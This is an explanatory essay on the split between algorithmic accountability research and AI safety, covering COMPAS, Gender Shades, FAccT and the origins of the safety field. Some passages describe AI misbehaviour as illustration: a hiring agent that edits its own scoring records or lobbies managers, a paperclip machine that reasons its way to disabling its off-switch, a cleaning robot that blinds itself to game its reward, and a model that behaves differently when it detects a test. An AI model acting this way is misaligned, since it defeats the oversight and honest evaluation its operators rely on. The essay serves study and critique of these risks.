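# How the algorithmic accountability movement and AI safety diverged, and what each missed

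## What were the two communities, and what did each mean by harm from AI?

Two research communities formed in the mid-2010s around the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do. The accountability community consists of researchers, journalists, lawyers and advocates who study and contest harms from algorithmic systems already in use, such as biased scores or unexplained refusals. The safety community consists of researchers and funders who try to prevent severe harm from increasingly capable AI, above all the loss of human control over it.

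Many writers call the accountability community "AI ethics" and the safety community "AI safety", though the labels are loose. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took leave in 2022 to work on safety at the AI company OpenAI, admitted that autumn that he had thought the two terms more or less synonymous a few months earlier. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and says the two differ mostly in emphasis. He lists bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use under ethics, and what happens once AI is broad and powerful enough to rival humanity for control under safety.

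"AI safety" is the harder term to define. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds no consensus on what it covers. The paper argues that it should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation, but concedes that people in the field often mean only catastrophic risks from future systems. According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a history by a founding research director of AISI, the British government's AI institute, people worried about human extinction took up "AI safety" around 2015 as a respectable umbrella term that also covered stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Around the same time, some of them began using "AI alignment" for their narrower concern, and "safety" has since drifted back towards meaning the risk of extinction. The director recently met a researcher who claimed to work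 on alignment and none of the crazy safety stuff, though five years ago the two terms might have been swapped.

Some people belong to both camps, though the number depends on how they are counted. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their keywords. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields. That figure overstates the overlap, because a single paper with keywords from both lists is enough to classify its author as "mixed". Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, and more than four in five collaborations stayed inside one field.

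### A hiring agent, seen from the accountability side

Suppose a large employer hands its recruitment to an AI agent that reads applications, looks up applicants' public work, ranks the candidates, sends the rejections and books the interviews. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent in its glossary as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight.

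For the accountability community, the source of harm is an ordinary algorithmic system. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1* (2020) defines an algorithmic system as an application, often built on mathematical optimisation, that performs tasks such as gathering, sorting and classifying data, making recommendations or taking decisions. This definition covers both spam filters and recruitment software, which differ in their use. The Council reserves "high risk" for systems whose decisions can have serious consequences for individuals, or which people cannot realistically avoid.

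Suppose 100,000 qualified people apply in a year and the agent wrongly rejects 2% of them. That may compare well with a tired human recruiter, but it is still 2,000 people. The mistakes may also fall unevenly. If 20,000 of the applicants are over fifty and the agent wrongly rejects 6% of them and 1% of everyone else, the overall rate is still 2%, but the older applicants, a fifth of the pool, bear 1,200 of the 2,000 mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the Council makes the general point that statistical models inevitably err and that errors multiply with the number of people a system affects.

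Algorithmic accountability concerns who must answer for those mistakes. Most writing on it starts from the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) breaks into seven parts: (1) a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which (2) the actor is obliged (3) to explain and justify (4) its conduct, (5) the forum can ask questions and (6) pass judgement, and (7) the actor may face consequences. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* adopts Wieringa's definition of algorithmic accountability as the case where the thing to explain is an algorithmic system.

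Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, reduce this to four questions: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. In their account, the accountable party need not have caused the harm directly; it may be the one with the money to pay or the ability to explain. The forum may be a regulator, a journalist or an advocacy group. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party, often acting through the courts. The last part of Bovens's list separates accountability from transparency. The employer is being transparent if it sends a rejected applicant a printout of her scores, but there is no accountability if nobody has to take her questions and nothing happens to anyone when the scores turn out to be wrong. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, requires the relation to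 have an actor, a forum, standards, a process and consequences, and it does not hold if any of these is missing.

In practice it often does not hold, for reasons that predate machine learning. Cooper and colleagues revisit four barriers that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of the paper, described in 1996, and all four fit the hiring agent. The employer blames the vendor and the vendor blames the company that trained the underlying model, which is the problem of "many hands". Someone calls the wrongful rejection a bug, as if bugs were unavoidable. The recruiter says the computer decided. The vendor's terms of service disclaim liability for a product the vendor still owns.

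An appeals desk would not settle the more basic question of whether the employer should use the hiring agent at all. The Council of Europe wants states to provide for redress and for abandoning systems that fail human rights standards. In some cases it wants them to require that a system not be used at all, for instance where it is so opaque that human oversight becomes impractical.

### The same agent, seen from the safety side

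A safety researcher would start with the agent's goal. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, but intentions are hard to specify. The employer wants good colleagues but cannot measure that when the agent ranks candidates, so it scores the agent on something measurable, such as the share of shortlisted candidates whom managers go on to hire. An agent that gets very good at raising this share may shortlist only people who resemble the existing staff. It would then meet the employer's target without doing what the employer intended, a failure that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice.

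Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification, and the system built to it, meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. The hiring agent might pass verification but fails validation.

Testing may miss such faults because an agent may behave well in tests and differently in use. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, an evaluation group, tested a version of Anthropic's language model Claude, the model's output so often expressed awareness of being tested that Apollo did not regard the results as reliable evidence of alignment.

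AI systems can do more harm as they become more capable and autonomous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, points out that because agents act on their own, people have less time to step in before a failure does damage. If the hiring agent had more skill and wider permissions, it could edit the records the employer uses to compute the agent's score, or write to managers and persuade them to hire its candidates. Either may be easier than finding good people.

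The safety community worries about the same fault in systems much more powerful than a recruitment tool. Häggström argues that it is possible to build machines vastly better than humans at the skills that matter for taking over the world, and that this could happen fairly soon. Unless their makers align the machines' goals very closely with human values, the machines may pursue other goals at people's expense. They need not be malicious, because for almost any goal it helps to stay switched on, gather resources and hide one's intentions from anyone who might interfere. The feared outcome is "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Häggström, who says his sympathies lie mostly with the safety side, grants that this argument is not a theorem.

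The two views overlap when the agent favours people who resemble the existing staff. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to see a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers see a social and technical system that reproduces old inequities, and in this case both are right. The views diverge when an employer wants to keep older people out. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) shows that even specialists disagree about what they are aligning and with what. In the most modest sense it identifies, an AI system is aligned when it reliably does the tasks its users give it. An agent that faithfully carries out a discriminatory brief is aligned in that sense, but for the accountability community it is a textbook harm. An agent could also satisfy the accountability community, with equal error rates for every group and a well-staffed appeals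 desk, and still worry safety researchers because it behaves differently whenever it detects a test.

### Extinction, altruism and the frontier

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Much of the early support for work on such risks from AI came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Its members look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, presents alignment as a model example, noting that a few thousand people work on it while hundreds of thousands or more work on making AI more powerful.

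The same introduction links alignment to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Critics often have in mind a stronger form, which holds that it is *the* key priority. But a person can worry about existential risk from AI without being a longtermist of any kind, since concern for people alive now is reason enough if they think the danger is high this century.

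"Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but the term now also has a legal meaning. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes as the first frontier-model safety law in the United States. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law covers models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 computing operations, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Because that threshold will become outdated, the California Department of Technology must reconsider the definition every year, starting by January 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

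A program that only scores CVs would fall far below the threshold. The hiring agent might well run on a model above it, in which case the same product would be both an algorithmic system that rejects job applicants and a use of the technology that most worries the safety community.

### A short timeline

- **2014:** The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a bestseller that makes the case for work on alignment.
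- **May 2016:** The newsroom ProPublica reports racial bias in a score that US courts use to predict reoffending.
- **June 2016:** Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early technical agenda for the safety community.
- **2018:** The accountability community's main conference, now called FAccT, meets for the first time, as FAT*.
- **April 2020:** The Council of Europe adopts its recommendation on algorithmic systems and human rights.
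- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT.
- **Spring 2023:** Two open letters carry the risk of extinction from AI into the headlines.
- **November 2023:** Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.
- **September 2025:** California's governor signs SB 53.
- **February 2026:** The second International AI Safety Report appears.
- **July 2026:** More than 100 contributors from 13 countries issue the second Singapore Consensus on safety research.

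### When does a community count as having missed something?

Hindsight makes it easy to accuse either community of missing things, so both need to be judged by the same standard. A community missed an issue if it could have raised it with what was known then, if it gave the issue little attention or denied it, and if later evidence shows that the issue was important.

The first avoids blaming people for what they could not have foreseen. Nobody should fault a 2016 audit of recruitment software for overlooking a quirk of language models that did not yet exist. Under the second, a community that debated a danger at length but misjudged its size was wrong about the danger but did not miss it. Leaving a subject to others does not excuse a community, though, if none of its members checked whether those others were dealing with it.

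The third condition is awkward to apply because some harms have more direct evidence than others. Harms from systems in use can be traced through court files and rejected applicants. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory, according to the International AI Safety Report. The report calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may act badly if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. The test has the same difficulty, because the absence of a catastrophe so far proves neither the safety community nor the sceptics right. Lesser events, such as a model behaving differently when it is being tested, can count as evidence, but only for what they show.

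## How did the algorithmic accountability movement begin, and what did it establish?

Lawyers, journalists and computer scientists came to algorithmic accountability separately, and between 2013 and 2018 they became a community with its own conference. Their concern dates back at least to 1996, when Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability that Cooper and colleagues have since revisited. In the 2010s, outsiders began measuring the error rates of commercial systems whose workings they could not see, and they published the results.

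### Arrest advertisements and a White House review

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, searched for her name on Google and got an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, which sells public records, had no arrest record for her. A search for "Jill Schneider" brought up a neutral advertisement from the same company, although it had an arrest record under that name.

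In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) checked whether this was a pattern. She took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on names that parents gave mainly to black or mainly to white babies. The advertisements appeared only when a search matched a full name the advertiser had bid on, so she collected 2,184 full names of real people from the web and searched for them on two sites that carried Google's advertisements. Searches for names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine produced an advertisement suggesting an arrest 81 to 95% of the time, depending on the site, compared with 0 to 60% for names such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma. The gap was smaller across the whole sample. On the site with more of the advertisements, a black-identifying name was 25% more likely to produce one that suggested an arrest. There were a few exceptions, including Dustin, a name parents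 give mostly to white boys, which produced the arrest wording at least 81% of the time.

Sweeney could show the disparity but not its cause. An advertiser gives Google several possible texts and a bid, and Google's software picks which text to display, so the bias might have come from the advertiser, the software or users' clicking habits. Instant Checkmate said it had sent Google the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first name. Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement* records that Google and Instant Checkmate both denied racial profiling. Sweeney also pointed out that American employment law has a test for practices that harm one group more than another, but that it does not cover an ad hinting at an arrest that never happened.

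In January 2014 President Obama asked his counsellor John Podesta to lead a 90-day review of "big data". The resulting report, the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014), cited Sweeney's study and warned that data analysis could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in housing, credit, employment, health and education. It also raised the concern that companies might "digitally redline" unwanted groups, a phrase highlighted in Orrick's *White House Big Data Review Addresses Discrimination, Privacy Risks* (2014). Redlining was the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. *White House Publishes Report on "Big Data and Future of Privacy"* (2014), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, lists the review's six recommendations. Five concern privacy and data protection, and the other asks the government to build technical expertise to stop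 discrimination.

The review included three workshops. According to the blog post *EEOC's Next Step in Preserving Values* (2014), the newly founded Data & Society Research Institute in New York co-hosted the one on the social, cultural and ethical side of big data.

### From a workshop to a conference

That December, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt ran a one-day workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency, known as FAT/ML, at the machine-learning conference NIPS in Montreal. The programme, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, quotes the White House review and adds, "Our workshop takes up this call." The workshop turned a civil rights concern into questions for engineers about whether a classifier can stay accurate without discriminating, which formal properties make it fair, and how to test an existing system for compliance with a policy.

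The mathematician Cathy O'Neil described the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog, mathbabe. When she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, nobody else was paying attention to them, as far as she knew. That day, Michael Tschantz explained how he and Anupam Datta had created fake web users who differed only in gender. They found that Google showed the "men" far more advertisements for jobs paying over $200,000, though the advertisements were actually for career coaching. Sorelle Friedler presented a way to correct a biased ranking by comparing people only with others in their own group, which O'Neil recognised as affirmative action and welcomed. Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed cryptographic proofs that an institution had applied the same algorithm to everyone. O'Neil noted that such a proof would not show whether the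 algorithm was fair.

David Robinson and Harlan Yu, who worked with civil rights groups, asked how to persuade politicians. The people in the room decided they needed stories, preferably with innocent victims.

Two books soon reached a wider public. *The Black Box Society* (2015), by the law professor Frank Pasquale, described the secret scores and rankings that companies apply to people, and O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) described opaque models that harm large numbers of people. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016 to campaign against biased software. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017 to study the social consequences of AI.

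The workshop grew into a conference, FAT*, which met at New York University's law school in February 2018. In a press release, the organisers announced 17 peer-reviewed papers, more than 450 attendees, and funding from foundations as well as Google and Facebook. Sweeney gave a keynote. The papers in PMLR's *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018) cover subjects from feedback loops in predictive policing to gender stereotypes in Bollywood films, and include some law and political philosophy. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery in 2019 and took the name FAccT after its 2020 meeting.

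### The COMPAS dispute

*Machine Bias*, an article ProPublica's journalists published in May 2016, did more than any other story to make the subject famous. It examined COMPAS, a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. According to the article, the scores are based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from records, and Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret. In Broward County, Florida, the scores mainly informed decisions about whether to release defendants before trial.

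ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the reporters' method. Through a public records request, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. They dropped those scored at parole or probation, matched the rest to court records by name and date of birth, and looked for new charges within two years. On the score's scale of 1 to 10, they counted everything above "low" (5 or more) as higher risk. They then counted the score's errors for 7,214 people, a technique they borrowed from a 2006 study in which Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had found a similar racial gap in a different score.

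| ProPublica's results, Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders labelled low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those labelled higher risk who reoffended (precision) | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, ProPublica found that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

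Northpointe rejected the analysis, citing the last row of the table. A higher-risk label meant about the same thing for black and white defendants, since roughly six in ten of those given it in each group went on to reoffend. If anything, the label was slightly more accurate for black defendants. ProPublica replied that this might satisfy the judges who use the score, but that things looked very different to the people it wrongly classed as future criminals.

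*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's two-year dataset included too many reoffenders, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the precision figures but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect score cannot satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Write p for the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. Write PPV (positive predictive value) for the precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

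FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, 500 reoffend. A score with a false negative rate of 30% gives 350 of them a higher-risk label. If its precision is 60%, those 350 are 60% of everyone with the label, so about 233 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 47%, must have it too.

If a second group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 30%, and the precision and false negative rate stay the same, the score catches 210 of the 300 reoffenders. It also mislabels 140 of the 700 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of only 20%. The label is equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders, but someone who would not have reoffended is more than twice as likely to get the label in the first group.

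In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Both are probably too high, because they come from ProPublica's dataset, but the argument holds as long as they differ. If white defendants had the same precision and false negative rate as black defendants, their false positive rate would be about 27% under the formula, still far below the 45% for black defendants. Chouldechova also found that the imbalance remained when she raised the cutoff to count only scores above 7 as high risk, as some critics of ProPublica had proposed.

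A designer could equalise the error rates instead, but then a higher-risk label would be right more often in one group than in the other. With false positive and false negative rates of 30% in both invented groups, the label would be right 70% of the time in one and 50% in the other. A judge who knew this would have a reason to read the same label differently depending on the defendant's race.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had already proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They considered three fairness conditions. In each group, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk score should reoffend. The average score of those who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of those who do not. Scores can meet all three conditions only if both groups reoffend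 at the same rate or prediction is perfect. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to human judges as much as to software.

It is less clear how tightly this constrains designers in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports tests on 18 real datasets that allowed small disparities, and found many models that came close to fairness on several measures at once. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that near-fairness also requires the data to come close to one of the two exceptional cases, but their theorem leaves some room when the tolerated disparities are not tiny. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes another workaround, which is to keep the scores calibrated and separately equalise the error rates of the yes-or-no decisions based on them. But *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that when base rates differ,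 removing all information about group membership from the data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything useful for prediction. Designers can reduce the conflict, but someone still has to decide which disparity to accept and how large it can be.

That decision cannot be made statistically. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept and points out that the harm depends on how a court uses the score. Suppose a low-risk label brings one year in prison and a high-risk label three, and the false positive rate is 47% for one group and 20% for another. Among people who would not have reoffended, those in the first group would serve about six months longer on average. If the high-risk label led to a place in a support programme instead, the same errors would give the first group extra help.

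The base rates are also in doubt, because courts and researchers observe only arrests and charges, not crimes, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct. ProPublica quotes a 2013 Canadian study of a different risk score, which suggested that bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of "true" reoffending. Where it does, a score can pass all these fairness tests and still reproduce police bias.

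### Gender Shades

The COMPAS dispute was about what fairness means. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known paper of the first FAT* conference, dealt with a more basic failure, in which products worked well for some people and badly for others. It tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a photographed face as male or female.

"Gender Shades" first examined two existing collections of test photographs, in which 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. A company could score well on such a collection without learning how well its product worked on dark-skinned women, who made up only 4.4% of one of them. The researchers therefore built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and populations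 with mostly very dark or very light skin. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types as lighter and the three darkest as darker.

| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
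| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The overall figures look respectable, and a vendor could have quoted them honestly. Breaking the results down only by sex or only by skin tone would also have hidden much of the problem, because Face++ made fewer mistakes on darker-skinned men than on any other group. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the sample but accounted for well over half of each product's errors.

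Some of the African parliaments had worse photographs, which could have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa's parliament, where the portraits were consistent and members' skin colour varied widely. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They did not establish that skin colour itself was the cause, since it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data. They also did not test face recognition, which police use to identify particular people. The researchers expected worse results on everyday pictures, because the portraits were posed and well lit.

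The apparent remedy was to test on a balanced set of people, publish the results for each subgroup and fix the gaps. Publishing by subgroup later became central to the model card, a short standard report on a model's uses and limits. Buolamwini and Gebru added that accountability also needs consent and redress, which their paper did not cover.

### Repairing systems or refusing them

A more accurate classifier may not help the people it classifies. If the police use face recognition mostly against black residents, a more accurate system may make that easier. Pasquale built an account of the whole movement around this problem in *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, an essay for the LPE Project's blog on law and political economy. In his account, the first wave of research and activism tries to improve existing systems, while the second asks whether anyone should use them and, if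 so, who should govern them.

In his examples, first-wave researchers check whether a mental health app understands different accents, while second-wave critics ask whether cheap software is displacing trained therapists. In finance, first-wave researchers look for bias in credit scores. Second-wave critics look at the loans themselves, such as those from Kenyan phone apps that can cost 100% a year, and doubt that including more people in such a market benefits them.

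When he wrote, Pasquale thought the two waves were largely complementary, because critics who slowed the spread of a technology gave reformers time to fix it. He also foresaw clashes, and his main example was face recognition. Reformers might want more minority faces in the databases to reduce error rates, while opponents would see that as another way to draw people into a system that harms them.

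The waves overlapped more than the name suggests. At the first FAT* conference, Chelsea Barabas and colleagues had already presented a paper proposing that the debate on risk scores shift from prediction to intervention. The distinction between the waves still matters because it marks the limit of what measurement can settle. A court can use ProPublica's tables to see how the errors in risk scores fall on each group, but not to decide whether it should detain anyone because of what similar people did.

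### What the field found when it studied itself

Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, classified the 224 papers and abstracts the conference published from 2018 to 2021. Fairness was a topic in 69% of them, and transparency and accountability in 26% each. Most of the fairness work measured differences in outcomes between groups, as the COMPAS debate had, and little of it examined whether the procedure leading to a decision was fair. Work on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools and industry standards, which companies could apply to themselves. The papers contained little about regulation or how anyone would enforce it, a striking gap for a movement that began by objecting that nobody had to answer for the harm.

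The research also relied on a few convenient sources. Only about one paper in ten used original data. Of the 75 that used an existing dataset, about 13 used the COMPAS records, whose flaw had been public since 2019.

Laufer and colleagues also wrote to 918 people connected with the conference to ask for criticisms. Only 60 replied, so the answers show which complaints existed but not how common they were. Respondents thought the conference exposed people to other disciplines well, but they called it insular and too American in its assumptions. Some thought it too quick to improve a technology without asking whether it belonged where it was being used. Several distrusted the role of large technology companies, which could adopt a narrow measure of fairness and use it to excuse existing practice. One described a split between people who accept incremental change as progress and people who think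 only revolutionary change is enough, similar to the clash Pasquale had predicted.

The respondents also had similar politics. Two-thirds of those who described their views chose "liberal", and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". Laufer and colleagues, who also place themselves on the left, saw the conference's narrow range of politics as a weakness.

The category "long-term impact" covered 17% of the papers, but its most common subject was trust and disinformation. The survey also included a question about which further values the field should take up. Safety was one of nineteen values given in the answers, along with others such as agency and truth.

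## How did AI safety become a field of its own?

The accountability community began by measuring systems already in use, but the safety community grew out of an argument about machines that nobody had built. For about fifteen years, people discussed that argument mostly on web forums and in a few small institutes.

### From an institute to a bestseller

The worry behind AI safety is older than the field. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines became more efficient and worked at a higher "psychological level", they would come closer to dominating people.

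Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. It first aimed to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but changed course when Yudkowsky decided that such AI would be dangerous by default. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent safety researchers credit his writing, including a Harry Potter fan novel, with drawing them into the field.

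The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject a place in a university when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In a 2003 paper, he had imagined a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought this kind of reasoning to a mass audience.

Computer scientists mostly stayed away from the field. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe". They seem to have been less dismissive of AI risk in general. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) cites a 2016 poll of researchers who had published at the NIPS conference, in which 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI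 and only 12% wanted less. The question did not mention extinction, though, so some respondents may have been thinking of risks such as car crashes.

### The argument in steps

The core argument has three steps:

1. A capable system pursues the goal its makers gave it, even where they meant something else.
2. It is hard to write down a goal that covers everything people care about.
3. Almost any goal gives a system that can plan ahead a reason to resist correction.

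Greater intelligence makes the paperclip machine better at getting paperclips but does not change its goal. The machine may understand that its makers would be horrified, but its goal does not take their horror into account.

The makers could add a rule against harming anyone, but then they have to define harm. The machine gives no weight to anything its goal leaves out, and it will search through far more plans than the makers thought of when they wrote the definition.

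Simple arithmetic explains why a machine would resist correction. Suppose it expects to make a million paperclips if people leave it alone, but estimates a 30% chance that they will switch it off before it starts. Its expected output is 700,000. If disabling the switch takes as much effort as making 1,000 paperclips, doing so raises its expected output to 999,000. The same reasoning applies to machines with other goals, such as curing patients.

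The calculation assumes a system that forecasts its own future and acts on the result, which a program that sorts photographs does not do. Transformer lists the idea that AIs will be "rational agents" among the unsubstantiated claims circulated on LessWrong, the forum where much of this thinking developed. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the unstated assumptions behind such arguments and urge researchers to look less at the worst possible outcome and more at how AI is embedded in society. Critch and Krueger drop a different assumption, that the danger requires human-level or general intelligence. They think a narrower system could be enough.

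### Puerto Rico, OpenAI and Berkeley

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a meeting in Puerto Rico that brought people from MIRI and Oxford together with leading AI researchers from universities and companies. An open letter from the meeting called for research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding the potential pitfalls", and many in the field signed it. Elon Musk paid for a first round of research grants.

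The list of research priorities that accompanied the letter covered jobs, legal liability, privacy and autonomous weapons as well as the control of advanced systems. At that point safety researchers had not yet separated their subject from the ones other researchers studied.

That December Sam Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that intended to build highly capable AI for everyone's benefit. People who feared the technology were again helping to build it. In the early 2010s, according to Transformer, companies such as DeepMind in London had offered people interested in alignment more money, time and prestige than a university could. Émile Torres, who worked on AI safety before becoming one of its harshest critics, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive explains at most half of why these companies exist.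 Torres attributes the rest to belief, above all that superintelligence will bring either utopia or ruin.

In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Researchers there tried to solve the off-switch problem by making the machine unsure of its own goal. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first lets the owner decide, and the owner stops only bad plans, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain of its goal or estimates that its owner is a poor judge of plans.

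### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made AI safety respectable in machine learning, and it barely mentions superintelligence. Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. They thought that talk of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative and imprecise. Google Research's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), was blunter and called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

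Their running example is a robot that cleans an office, and it can go wrong in five ways.

- **Negative side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** its reward depends on finding no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, though it can rarely ask the owners.
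- **Safe exploration:** it should try out mopping strategies, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** what it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The robot knocks over the vase and disables its own vision because its objective is wrong. In the phone example, the designer knows what the robot should do but can't practically check its behavior often enough. The mop and factory examples are failures of learning, in which the objective may be fine but the robot has too little experience.

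None of these is easy to fix. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but the room contains countless other things it could break. Penalising every change to the room is worse, because the robot will then try to stop people from changing anything. Amodei and colleagues consider measuring the robot's effects against what would have happened had it done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause harm, for instance if the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

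A graduate student could run experiments on the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Several of its authors soon did, and Amodei and Paul Christiano helped develop training from human feedback. But with the problems framed this way, the original worry almost disappeared. "Concrete Problems" mentions resistance to being switched off, the most alarming step of the core argument, only in parentheses. Four years later, Critch and Krueger still knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They thought science-fiction headlines had put academics off the subject. They also pointed out that most of the relevant work applies to smaller problems too, so researchers naturally used those to explain it.

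### What the paper left to others

Amodei and colleagues open by saying that they strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, and then turn to "another class of problem". Near the end they return to these topics in a short list of related areas. Fairness gets six references and one line on how to make sure that machine-learning systems do not discriminate. They call research on the listed topics urgent and expect it to overlap fruitfully with their own. They also give MIRI and the Oxford institute a polite paragraph, under the heading of a "futurist community".

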